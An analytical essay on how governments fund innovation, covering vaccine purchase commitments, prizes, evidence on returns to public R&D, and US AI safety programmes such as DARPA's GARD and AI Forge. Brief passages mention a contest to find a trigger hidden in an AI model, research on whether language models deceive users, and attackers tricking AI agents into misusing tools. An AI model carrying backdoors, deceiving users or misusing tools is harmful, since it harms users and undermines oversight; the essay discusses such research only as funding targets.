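Kremer, Levin and Snyder point out in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that hold-up also affects vaccines that already exist. A factory is expensive too, so a company that expects hard bargaining will build a small one and leave many children without the vaccine. A fixed subsidy per dose does not solve this, because a company without competitors can collect the whole subsidy fund from a small factory, only more slowly. Donors therefore have to tie the money to how much the company agrees to supply.

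### The pneumococcal commitment

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines. The World Health Organization estimated at the time that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Gavi, an international body that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009 for 73 countries.

Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, and each company secured a share of the $1.5 billion subsidy fund equal to the share of those doses it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each began with 30 million doses a year, which entitled each of them to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. Over ten years that comes to $0.75 a dose on top of the price, but the companies received it on their early sales. The countries paid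 $0.20 a dose towards the price, and Gavi needed money from outside the fund to pay the rest.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine, and companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half of the children in Gavi's countries were getting all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. India, the largest country in the scheme, didn't join until 2017, and then in only five states. The price had fallen to $2.90 by about 2019, when lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives.

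It is much less certain how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. When the donors made their pledge, companies were already selling a pneumococcal vaccine in rich countries, and vaccines against the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. GSK and Pfizer probably didn't need the money to finish their vaccines. Kremer and colleagues concede that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived, or at what price, without the commitment.

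The economists compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over roughly the same years without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. They estimate that at the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer children would have had the pneumococcal vaccine by 2018, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. This is one comparison between two vaccines, and the economists who chose it had helped to design the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside assessment, says the paper's estimates need robustness checks.

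The commitment looks worthwhile even if the comparison greatly exaggerates its effect. The $1.5 billion, plus about $0.9 billion to buy and deliver the extra doses, comes to about $200 for each healthy year of life gained. If the commitment caused only a tenth of the difference, the cost would be about $1,300 for each healthy year. The World Health Organization counts a treatment as highly cost-effective if a healthy year costs less than a country's income per person, which averaged $1,638 in these countries.

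Activists complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. GSK and Pfizer both stayed in the scheme at $2.90, which suggests that at least one of them would have accepted less from the start. But Kremer and colleagues show why a donor might sensibly overpay. A cut from $3.50 to $2 saves $1.50 a dose. If other health programmes can buy a year of healthy life for $500, that saving buys 0.003 healthy years. If the companies refuse the lower price, the donor loses about 0.056 healthy years per dose, even after spending the money elsewhere. The cut is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of refusal is below about 5%. If other programmes could buy a healthy year for $150, the donor could accept a chance of up to 25%.

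### The anthrax vaccine that never arrived

In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores in the United States. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The country had an anthrax vaccine, but it required six doses over 18 months. Congress responded in 2004 with Project BioShield, which let the government agree to buy treatments up to eight years before it expected regulators to approve them. It was a $5.6 billion programme, according to Government Executive's *Continuing flaws in anthrax programs cited* (2006).

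The first big contract went to VaxGen, a biotechnology company that never had more than 120 staff. In November 2004 the health department promised it $877.5M for 75 million doses, payable only on delivery, with the first 25 million due within two years. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) distinguishes market risk from development risk. The contract removed the market risk, that nobody would buy a finished vaccine, but VaxGen still bore the whole risk of failing to develop one.

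That second risk was very large. VaxGen had not completed the mid-stage trials that set the dose, and it was still working on whether the vaccine would stay stable in storage. GAO collected three estimates of the chance of success, and multiplying each by the contract's value gives the revenue VaxGen could expect on average:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of success | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
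| A health department official | 80–90% | $702M–$790M |
| Industry experts, for vaccines at that stage | 30% | $263M |
| A VaxGen official | 10–15% | $88M–$132M |

The US drug regulator estimates that a new vaccine typically costs $500 million to $1.2 billion to develop, although other federal contracts were paying for some of VaxGen's early work. In theory, payment on delivery deters a company that privately expects to fail. VaxGen signed anyway because it was counting on the department to be flexible about deadlines, and the department extended them by two years in May 2006. A small company with few other sources of money may also have had little to lose.

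The government's requirements also changed. Any early use of the vaccine would have been under emergency rules, but the regulator did not issue its first draft guidance on those rules until seven months after VaxGen signed. Pharmaceutical Executive's *VaxGen asks HHS for compensation after the agency modifies testing requirements* reports that the department then ordered extra tests, and that VaxGen complained the department had offered no extra money for them. Meanwhile, the institute funding VaxGen's development work cancelled some later stages to pay for earlier ones that had run into trouble. VaxGen's chief scientist left. In November 2006 the regulator blocked the next trial because of doubts about the vaccine's stability, and in December the department cancelled the contract.

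The payment terms protected taxpayers from paying for a vaccine that did not work, but five years after the attacks the country still relied on the old one. GAO also reported that other biotechnology companies now doubted whether the government could clearly specify what it wanted, which would make its next purchase commitment less persuasive.

### Paying for the middle of development

One federal institute paid for early research on vaccines, and BioShield paid for finished ones. Between those stages, a company had to finance much of the work of running large trials and moving from laboratory batches to factory production. A big drug company can use profits from other products for this, but VaxGen had few ways to raise more money.

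In December 2006, the month the government cancelled VaxGen's contract, a new law gave it powers to fill this gap. The law established the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which could pay directly for advanced development, and let the health department pay up to half of a BioShield contract as the company reached agreed milestones. On a contract the size of VaxGen's, the department could pay almost $439M before delivery. Taxpayers could lose all of it if the vaccine failed at the last step, so the department had more reason to check a company's progress. More money would not have resolved the uncertainty about what the vaccine had to do.

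Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, combined the two kinds of funding on a much larger scale. The government paid some companies for trials and factories, and ordered doses before it knew which vaccines would work. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, treat these orders as similar to advance market commitments, and argue that such commitments have strong promise but need other support. Warp Speed is a poor guide to how large a commitment has to be, because demand for the vaccines was worldwide.

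### What a commitment needs

The buyer must be able to specify a product before anyone has made it. This was fairly easy for the pneumococcal vaccine because trials had already shown what such a vaccine could do. The anthrax contract came before the regulator had decided what evidence it would require. A specification can also become outdated, as the Orange Book's did. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after scientists have wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. They propose making users pay a small part of the price, so that the donor owes nothing for a product nobody wants. Companies with nearly finished products may also lobby for a specification that fits their own and excludes their rivals'.

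Then someone has to test whether a product meets the specification, using a test that an ineffective product is unlikely to pass. Regulators can check a vaccine in trials on people or animals. If judges decide by impression instead, competitors cannot tell what will win. The online essay *pulling on ai safety with money* describes an XPRIZE Foundation contest whose organisers changed the rules partway through and then awarded no grand prize, although several teams had met the published criteria.

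Companies also have to believe that the funder will pay. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5M for work on the future of AI. FTX then went bankrupt. Nick Beckstead, who had left the fund by then, told contestants that the fund would very probably not pay. A national government is unlikely to go bankrupt, but a company may not trust its promise if legislators have to approve the money again every year.

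### Prizes and purchase commitments for AI safety

The largest proposals are the hardest to specify. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or billions of dollars for major breakthroughs, for example in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, but does not define a breakthrough. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, considers a grand prize of "perhaps billions" for solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A varied panel of researchers would have to agree, with high certainty, that someone had solved it. Delaney doubts that anyone could write a technical specification for this and prefers rewards for smaller steps.

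In 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that an alignment prize would likely cost between $10 million and $2 billion. It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a question worth the money. On its middle estimate, a $1 billion prize would attract about 175,000 hours of research, or roughly $5,700 an hour. A $100 million prize might attract nearly as many hours, in which case a government would waste most of the money it spent on the larger one. These figures are guesses based on about 16 hours of work, and they assume that somebody wins the prize.

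Smaller targets are easier to judge. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding a trigger they had hidden in an AI model. They knew the answer, so they could check entries immediately. But a method that finds a planted trigger may not find a flaw that nobody planted. The essay on pull funding proposes paying for mathematical proofs that a model has some desirable property. A computer can check such a proof, but as with seL4, someone first has to state the right property. The essay also suggests paying for reductions in the risk of a model's weights being stolen, as measured by independent forecasters. A company could then earn the money by persuading the forecasters instead of improving its security.

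A reader of that essay objected that a prize may add little when a safety problem has a reliable automatic score, because AI systems can already work on it by trial and error. The essay's author answered that prizes suit problems where the goal is clear but partial progress is hard to score. Few alignment problems seem to fit that description at present, and Delaney warns that the approaches researchers favour can change within a year. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which proposes prizes of at least $1M for AI projects that benefit the public, lists 18 earlier prizes. Organisers had awarded 12 of them in full, after a median of three years, and one in part. Two had ended without an award, and three were still open. Because these examples were selected, they may make prizes in general look more successful than they are.

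Hardware is the best candidate for a purchase commitment. Delaney suggests ordering a set number of devices that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Governments might want these to check that others were keeping to an agreement. An engineer can specify what such a device must do and cost, and the buyer can pay hackers to attack it, as DARPA did with its helicopter. Few data-centre owners would choose to buy one, so a company that developed it would depend on governments and face the full hold-up problem. Delaney names no price or quantity. Governments might also no longer want the devices if no agreement followed, but a binding order would still make them pay.

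*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the US Commerce Department promise chip companies easier access to export markets if they build specified security features into their AI chips. This commitment would need no public money. CNAS estimates that leading companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. The reward could be large, because these companies lose a great deal of money when they cannot export. But export rules depend on relations with China and on who is president, and a company would have to spend money on the features years before it knew whether the department would keep its promise. A cash commitment with the money already set aside would cost taxpayers more, but companies could rely on it.

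## What studies find about returns to public research and defence buying

Famous cases are a biased sample. Historians write about the integrated circuit because it succeeded, and hardly anyone remembers the Navy's Tinkertoy scheme. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that careful statistical studies of single programmes have a similar weakness, because one programme may not represent public research funding in general. FAS's *Research Agenda* says the field still cannot answer basic questions about what research spending produces, for whom, how soon, and compared with what alternative.

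The effect of public research funding is hard to isolate because governments tend to fund fields that already look promising, and those fields might have grown without the money. Economists therefore look for changes in spending that had some unrelated cause, such as a war, or compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. The best of these studies suggest that public research money usually adds to private research. Almost all of them measure research spending, patents, publications or productivity, and none measures whether anything became safer.

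### Does public money bring in private money?

After the attacks of September 2001, several rich countries spent much more on defence research. Aircraft makers got a larger share of that money than food companies did, for reasons that had little to do with how promising aircraft research had become. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used differences like this to test whether public research money crowds out private research spending. They studied industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual French firms. To avoid confusing cause and effect, they used changes in each industry's predicted defence research spending.

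The study found that when public research funding for an industry or firm rose by 10%, its privately funded research rose by 5 to 6%, an effect called crowding in. ITIF (2019), a technology think tank, quoted 4.3% from an early version of the study, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the method. The extra private research also raised productivity, and private research rose in the same industry in other countries.

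The percentages can be turned into dollars:

extra private research per public dollar = e × (private spending / public spending)

where e is the percentage rise in private research for each 1% rise in public funding. If companies in an industry spend $3 billion on research, the government spends $1 billion and e is 0.5, an extra public dollar brings in $1.50 of private money.

The same formula gives absurd results for AI. If companies spend $100 billion on AI research and a government spends $100 million, a 10% increase in the government's budget would cost $10 million and supposedly bring in $5 billion of private research. Moretti and colleagues estimated an average over industries with a very different mix of public and private money, so their figure can't predict how AI companies would respond to a small safety programme. The extra private research might also go into making AI systems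 more capable.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied a larger and older example, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. During the Second World War, it paid American companies and universities to work on radar, medicines and other technologies. They compared places and technologies that got a lot of this money with those that got little. Patenting grew faster in the places with more wartime research, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. Those places also gained new high-technology firms and jobs.

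Officials chose contractors who could help win the war, and some of the strongest, such as MIT, might have pulled ahead in peacetime too. Gross and Sampat also measure where innovation happened and in which fields, not how much the whole country gained. Their study still makes it plausible that one burst of spending can leave lasting centres of expertise. But decades of Cold War defence budgets also supported those centres, and a government that funds AI safety for five years can't count on similar support.

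### Civilian and defence research compared

To find out what the whole economy gains from government research, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, collected every research appropriation from 1947 to 2019 at five American agencies: the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation. These agencies account for about 90% of federal research spending.

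Fieldhouse and Mertens then read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress had made each of 257 large changes. They set aside 46 that were responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for medical research in the 2009 stimulus. They kept changes with other motives, such as the creation of NASA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. For each point up to 15 years ahead, they estimated

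later productivity = constant + γ × (change in appropriations) + controls + error

where γ is the effect they wanted to know. Productivity here is total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. The controls include past productivity, existing research and share prices in innovative industries, in case Congress was reacting to a technology that was about to take off anyway.

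An increase in appropriations that raised the government's stock of civilian research by 1% eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%. The effect became clear only after eight years or more. Some of it came indirectly, because state and local governments also built more schools and roads. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that the effect was about 0.06% without the contribution of this infrastructure.

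That stock averaged 3.9% of GDP, so an extra dollar of it raised yearly output by roughly 0.06 / 0.039, or $1.50. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate returns of 140 to 210%, which is very high for any investment. An earlier version of their paper, *The Returns to Government R&D*, gave 150 to 300%. They conclude that the United States has spent far too little on civilian research.

Defence research did not clearly raise productivity within 15 years, and the estimates varied widely with the method. One reason may be that military research is often secret, and more of the money goes into developing products than into basic knowledge. The benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear.

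Moretti and colleagues found productivity gains from defence research, while Fieldhouse and Mertens did not. One possible reason is that Moretti and colleagues compared industries with each other. If a defence programme draws engineers from car companies to aircraft companies, research in the aircraft industry grows, but the country may gain little. Fieldhouse and Mertens look at the whole economy, where such movements cancel out. They found that private research rose after an increase in defence appropriations, but the rise later reversed. However, one country's history contains few large changes in defence research, so their method could miss a real effect. Antolin-Diaz and Surico, whom Fieldhouse and Mertens cite, find that military spending does raise productivity in the long run.

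AI safety research is more like the civilian spending if universities and public institutes do it and publish the results. A secret military programme to test AI weapons would produce less that outsiders could use. But most of the extra civilian money in the study went to NASA, followed by the NIH, and neither is much like a group of researchers studying whether language models deceive their users.

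Productivity is also a poor measure of safety. If a new method stopped chatbots from helping fraudsters, would-be victims would keep their savings, but business output might hardly change. Economists' estimates of returns could therefore miss most of a safety programme's intended benefits. They could also make a programme that did nothing for safety look good, if it trained engineers who went on to build profitable products.

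ARI, a group that campaigns for federal action on AI, points out that NIH funding increased the number of patents without crowding out private investment, and argues that the government could do the same for AI assurance. But drug companies built on the NIH's discoveries because they could profit from them, and companies may have no profitable use for a test that reveals a danger to third parties.

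### Open competitions and promised contracts

Defence agencies can also influence research through the way they buy. In *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (2021), Belenzon and Cioaca linked federal contracts to American listed companies from 1980 to 2015 and used the companies' scientific publications to measure their research. They argue that companies invest in science when the winner of a research contract can expect large production orders afterwards without competing again.

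This fits the theory of purchase commitments, and it helps explain why so few companies built A1 systems under the Orange Book, which offered a rating but no order. A guaranteed order has a drawback, though, because the government gives up competition when it spends the most. Companies with strong laboratories are also more likely to win contracts, and statistical methods can only partly separate that from the effect of the contracts. A company could publish many papers without making its products safer.

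The US Air Force awards research contracts to small companies through competitions, which traditionally asked for specific technologies. In 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. In *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2021), Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared companies that scored just above the cut-off for an award with those that scored just below it. These companies should be about equally good, so a later difference between them probably comes from the award.

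Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital, obtain patents and win ordinary defence contracts. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on any of these, but it made the company more likely to win another small-business contract of the same kind, and some companies had apparently come to rely on winning competitions for income.

For exploratory work, an agency funding AI safety should probably let applicants propose their own projects, since officials often don't know what is possible. But an open competition that measured success by venture capital investment could favour a better customer-service chatbot over a method for detecting sabotage. Venture capitalists invest in companies that they expect to sell a lot, and the previous sections suggest that the safety work most in need of public money is work that customers won't pay for.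 The agency could limit applications to a particular danger, leave the method open, and judge the results by independent tests.

### When the money goes into pay

Research spending mostly pays for people, and a larger budget does not immediately increase the number of experienced researchers. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) uses American survey data on earnings to examine the effects of changes in federal research spending. Goolsbee found that a significant part of the extra money went into higher pay for scientists and engineers already working in the field, especially those in defence-related specialities such as physics and aeronautics. He calculated that studies which ignored this had overstated the effect of research spending by 30 to 50%.

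If total spending on researchers' pay rises by g per cent, and each 1% rise in pay brings in s per cent more researchers, then for small changes

growth in research = g × s / (1 + s)

If s is 1, half of the extra money pays for more research and half goes to raises. If s is 0.25, only a fifth pays for more research. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 safety researchers who each earn $200,000, an extra $20M a year would then add about 20 researchers, not the 100 you get by dividing $20M by $200,000.

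Higher pay also affects research that the government does not fund. Companies have to match it to keep their staff, so the same private budget employs fewer people. A government programme can then crowd out private research even if companies don't cut their spending. A rise in private spending is therefore weak evidence of crowding in, because part of it may go to paying the same people higher salaries.

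The problem is probably serious in the short run for AI safety, where experienced people are scarce and large companies bid for them. A small public institute may have no effect on the job market, and will either fail to fill its posts or hire from universities and charities.

Over a longer period, public money can increase the supply of researchers. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that higher civilian appropriations led to more doctorates in science and engineering and more working researchers. A government that expects a shortage could therefore spend some of its safety money on doctoral places before it launches large research programmes. Many graduates may join AI companies and work on something other than safety, but that would still ease the competition for staff.

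### Longer grants and unstable budgets

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. The NIH usually funds a defined project for a shorter period and is stricter about renewal. The study compared the institute's investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers, and adjusted for differences in their earlier work.

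Judging by the comparison, the institute's scientists published about 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also explored newer subjects and published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones. We would expect this if security encourages people to take risks.

However, the institute also gave its scientists generous budgets, prestige and expert feedback, and the study cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of more time. The institute may also have chosen scientists whose promise did not show in their publication records. Even so, this finding is more likely to carry over to AI safety than the productivity estimates are, because it concerns how researchers behave when failure is likely. It applies best to exploratory work such as mathematical safety guarantees, and less well to work such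 as maintaining a vulnerability database, which needs steady funding but not the freedom to pursue new ideas.

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina and colleagues, 2023) links grants at 22 American universities to the later careers, papers and patents of the people they supported. It follows researchers before and after a large temporary fall in federal funding for their narrow speciality, and compares them with researchers whose fields had no such fall. After a cut, researchers published less and were less likely to start high-technology firms. They patented more, but the patents tended to be of lower quality. Private funders replaced some of the lost money, and more of the results became company property.

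Patents rose after the cuts but publications fell, so someone who counted only patents would have concluded that the cuts were good for innovation. The loss of publications matters more for AI safety, because open publications are often the public good that the government is trying to buy. Private money may keep a safety laboratory open after a federal cut, but the company that pays can ask for exclusive use of the results. The laboratory may also lose staff, as the Australian seL4 group did even though new funders appeared within months.

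### How much safety would justify the cost?

Nobody has measured the return on AI safety spending, but analysts can use break-even analysis to estimate how large it would have to be to justify the cost. RAND applied this method to a major US investment in research on AI trustworthiness in a March 2026 paper. According to the discussion website Society Speaks (2026), RAND examined whether such an investment could be justified across plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. An October 2025 RAND report had applied similar reasoning to ways of preventing and responding to AI disasters.

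A simple version of the calculation, with invented numbers that are not RAND's, starts from the condition

a × (r × L + G) ≥ m × C

Here C is the yearly cost of the programme and m is the marginal cost of public funds. L is the yearly loss from AI accidents and misuse without any of the research, r is the share of that loss the research prevents, and G is the gain from people using AI they would not otherwise have trusted. The programme's additionality, a, is the share of these benefits that would not have occurred without it.

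Suppose the programme costs $10 billion a year, each public dollar costs society $1.30, and AI causes $100 billion of losses a year. If none of the research would have happened without the programme and wider use brings no gain, the research must prevent 13% of the losses to break even. If companies would have done half of it anyway, the threshold doubles to 26%. A $6 billion gain from wider use then lowers it to 20%.

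The case for the hypothetical programme depends heavily on the assumed losses. A few incidents of $1 billion each would not come close to justifying it, but many might. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life, and cites scenarios that cost from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson also argues that countries that manage such incidents well could gain more from AI than countries that merely develop it first.

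Including even a small chance of catastrophe changes the result greatly. At $10 million per life, the death of everyone in the United States would be a loss of about $3,400 trillion. The hypothetical programme would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of that loss by about one in 260,000 a year. By similar reasoning, Jones argues that a 1% risk over the next two decades could justify spending as much as 5% of GDP a year, if the spending is effective enough.

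With a threshold this low, almost any programme can seem worth funding, including one that achieves nothing. The calculation does not help a government choose between two programmes either, since both will pass. For more ordinary harms, a government could try to measure r. It could choose some hospitals or agencies by lottery to receive a new safety tool a year before the others, then compare how many AI failures each group has. This would be better evidence than any study of patents, though it would not settle how much the tool reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

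## US research programmes from Explainable AI to AI Forge

In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, have been paying researchers to work on AI safety tools since at least 2017. Their earlier programmes produced some usable software, though a company had started part of it on its own. In June 2026 the two agencies launched a joint programme, AI Forge, for problems they believe industry neglects. Nearly 130 universities responded, but in late November the programme's website still showed no awards.

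### How DARPA and NSF choose projects

A DARPA programme begins with a manager, whom the agency hires for a few years, often from a university or company. The manager sets a technical goal and pays several teams to pursue it in different ways. Each phase of the work ends in tests, and a team that misses its milestones can lose its funding. The programme stops on a fixed date, typically after three to five years according to Granted, a company that helps applicants find grants. By then the manager hopes to have found a military service or company to take over the results. DARPA's helicopter programme followed this pattern, and hackers attacked the vehicles after each phase.

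Paying several teams makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work. If k teams each have a chance p of success, and their chances are independent, then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each team has a 25% chance of success, a single team will probably fail, but four teams have a 68% chance of producing at least one success. Suppose each team needs $2M for a first phase and $6M for a second. Funding all four to the end costs $32M. If the test after the first phase reliably identifies the best team, DARPA can drop the other three and spend at most $14M.

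The saving depends on whether the milestone is a good test. A manager can check whether a hacker broke into a helicopter's computers, but researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a language model is deceiving its users. A poor milestone could lead DARPA to drop the team it should have kept.

NSF mostly lets researchers propose their own questions. Panels of outside scientists judge the proposals, and under one large computer science call that Granted reproduces, applicants can submit year-round. Grants usually run for several years, and researchers can follow an unexpected result without asking whether it still serves a military goal. This suits early work, when it is too soon to set sensible milestones, but nobody is responsible for making different grant-holders' methods work together or for testing them against each other.

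### What the earlier programmes left behind

DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to help people judge when to trust an AI system that gave answers without reasons. Eleven teams built systems that explained their decisions, and another studied the psychology of explanation. One common technique was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the system's answer. If a system labels a photograph "tank" and the map highlights the mud around the vehicle, an analyst has reason to doubt the label.

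The teams tested their explanations on users. The programme's managers concluded in 2021 that people preferred systems that provided explanations, but that explanations improved people's work only if the task was difficult enough for help to matter. Explanations that were hard to interpret could make people perform worse.

The programme gathered its software in a public Explainable AI Toolkit. The software company Kitware continued to develop the toolkit's saliency-map code after the programme ended, with support from the Pentagon's central AI office. But the programme left the scientific problem unsolved. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the June 2026 report that sets the new programme's agenda, states that many current methods still show only that some feature was correlated with a decision, and that military users need to know what caused it.

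The second programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), dealt with inputs designed to fool an AI system, such as stickers that make a car's camera misread a stop sign. DARPA announced it in 2019 and wound it down in 2024. Researchers had published many defences that worked against the attacks they were designed for but failed against others. GARD's teams therefore built Armory, a platform for running many attacks against many defences under the same conditions, and released a set of photographs of printed patches that confuse image recognition.

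GARD also paid for work on IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences. IBM released the first version in 2018, before GARD existed, and gave the library to a Linux Foundation body in 2020, so DARPA can claim credit only for additions to it. Armory is more likely to have needed public funding, since a company gains little from a neutral platform that might show its own defence failing. DARPA passed GARD's results to the Pentagon's AI office, but this does not show that anyone uses them to protect systems in the field. Attackers' methods have also changed. By 2026 DARPA was worried about AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own, and about attackers who trick them into misusing their tools.

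NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was smaller and partly funded by two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It opened in 2023 and offered about $20M over two rounds. NSF announced the first $10.9M of grants that autumn. Applicants had to propose ways to design systems that learn from data and stay safe with high confidence, including in conditions their designers did not foresee, such as a self-driving car meeting an unfamiliar kind of roadworks.

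The second round's deadline was in January 2024, and the call listed no later ones. The grants run for several years, so some of the work continued after that. They mainly produce papers and trained students, with no common toolkit to maintain. The charities might have given their share to safety researchers anyway. In that case, NSF added its own money and reached academics who had never applied to a charity for a grant.

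In 2026 DARPA also opened CLARA, a programme that aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can check the logical steps behind a system's conclusions. It is too new to judge, but its approach is closer to the proofs behind seL4 than to saliency maps.

None of these programmes was large by DARPA's standards. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts the agency's AI spending from 2018 under one campaign, AI Next, at more than $2 billion. Most of that campaign aimed to make AI more useful to the armed forces. A later initiative, AI Forward, emphasised trustworthiness.

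### The proposal that came before AI Forge

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon 2025), a memo published in June by the think tank FAS, proposed that DARPA and NSF jointly lead a consortium of government, AI companies and universities. Companies would lend their models and computing power. In return, publicly funded researchers would work on the companies' problems, and the companies would have the right to sell products based on the results.

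The memo argues for public money in three areas where companies have little commercial incentive: understanding the unexpected abilities of large models, protecting AI hardware and data centres from hostile states, and preventing failures that arise when many agents interact, where it may be unclear who is liable.

Kraprayoon also matches the type of funding to how developed the technology is. NSF would make small, fast grants for early ideas. According to the memo, more than 10% of the projects in an earlier NSF scheme of this kind were tied to transformative results. For a well-defined product, such as a secure computing cluster for training large models, the government could use an advance market commitment. A fellowship would fund doctoral students and young researchers, some of whom would run the fast grants. It would cost about $40M a year, including the budget for those grants. Agencies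 could start with existing funds, but Kraprayoon thinks only a named programme with its own appropriation would survive changes of staff.

A month later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told DARPA to launch a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with NSF and CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST. This closely resembles the memo, though the dates alone do not show that the memo influenced the plan. Hardware security was dropped, and none of the 15 problems DARPA later chose is mainly about protecting chips, data centres or model weights, although the experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed rated several such areas as important and as needing more than $10M.

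### Fifteen challenges, then nine

In January 2026 DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies, which it has not named, and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on the problems that AI Forge should tackle, and DARPA published them in June:

| Field | Aims of the five challenges |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (understanding why AI systems act as they do) | Find what inside a model causes a decision; trace failures that develop over many steps, without seeing the model's internals; produce reliable explanations automatically; follow an agent's plans and actions; check AI-generated science that goes beyond human expertise |
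| Control (keeping AI systems to what people intend) | Make models that follow instructions and ask for help when unsure; record where every component came from; limit what agents can do; correct agents while they work; predict performance in use from tests |
| Robustness (withstanding deliberate attack) | Tolerate corrupted training data; resist attackers who adapt; keep groups of agents working when some are compromised; protect systems that go on learning after release; agree on common measures of robustness |

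DARPA promised to revise the list every six months. The second list had appeared by 25 November 2026 in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. The list has nine challenges in four fields. The new field, assurance, covers checking scientific results that exceed human expertise, which used to come under interpretability, and keeping the evidence for a system's reliability up to date as conditions change. The control field now explicitly includes keeping people in charge of AI systems that do research on their own.

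Frequent revision avoids the Orange Book's problem of fixed classes, but it also gives universities less time to build expertise in a research question before the government changes it.

### How a university gets the money

Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the programme, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the process:

1. Riverside Research sends a call for proposals to the universities that have joined.
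2. Each university may submit one summary of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. A Governing Council chooses which teams may present their ideas at a Pitch Day, and then picks the winners.
4. Riverside Research signs a subcontract with each winner, for 12 months of work.
5. The teams demonstrate their results to the Council.

DARPA opened its AI Forge programme to universities in June 2026 with a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026). In it, the agency expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3M or more. The first round capped awards at $1.5M, including salaries and overheads. Computing is extra and has no fixed limit, and teams estimate the cloud computing or commercial model credits they need.

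The Pentagon gave a figure of $40M for AI Forge, without specifying the period it covers, in a statement published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. At $1.5M each, that would fund about 26 projects, before computing and administration costs.

Winners must share their results, preferably under licences that let anyone use, change and sell the software. Kraprayoon's plan would instead have given the companies commercial rights under a consortium agreement. Open licences bring the programme closer to producing a public good, since a hospital or a small developer could use a tool without joining a consortium.

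Limited access to models could hinder interpretability research. Credits for a commercial model normally let researchers only send it questions and read its answers. To find which mechanism caused an answer, they need access to the model's internals. Academics can study the internals of models whose weights are public, but the results may not carry over to the strongest systems. DARPA has promised universities access to frontier models without specifying whether this includes the models' internals.

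### Where AI Forge stood in November 2026

DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its June request and called this proof of an urgent national demand, though it shows only that universities want research money. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reported that the first round of applications had closed by 27 August. At about that time, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes.

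On 25 November the site still gave 23 October as the date of the next schedule. It listed no awards, and neither had DARPA's own page a month earlier. Riverside Research may have signed contracts without announcing them, and a few months is not long for a new federal programme to choose its first projects. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, there had been a workshop, two lists of problems and an application process, but no published research.

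### Does industry neglect these problems?

DARPA justifies AI Forge on grounds of additionality, arguing in its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that many of the most important problems for national security remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use.

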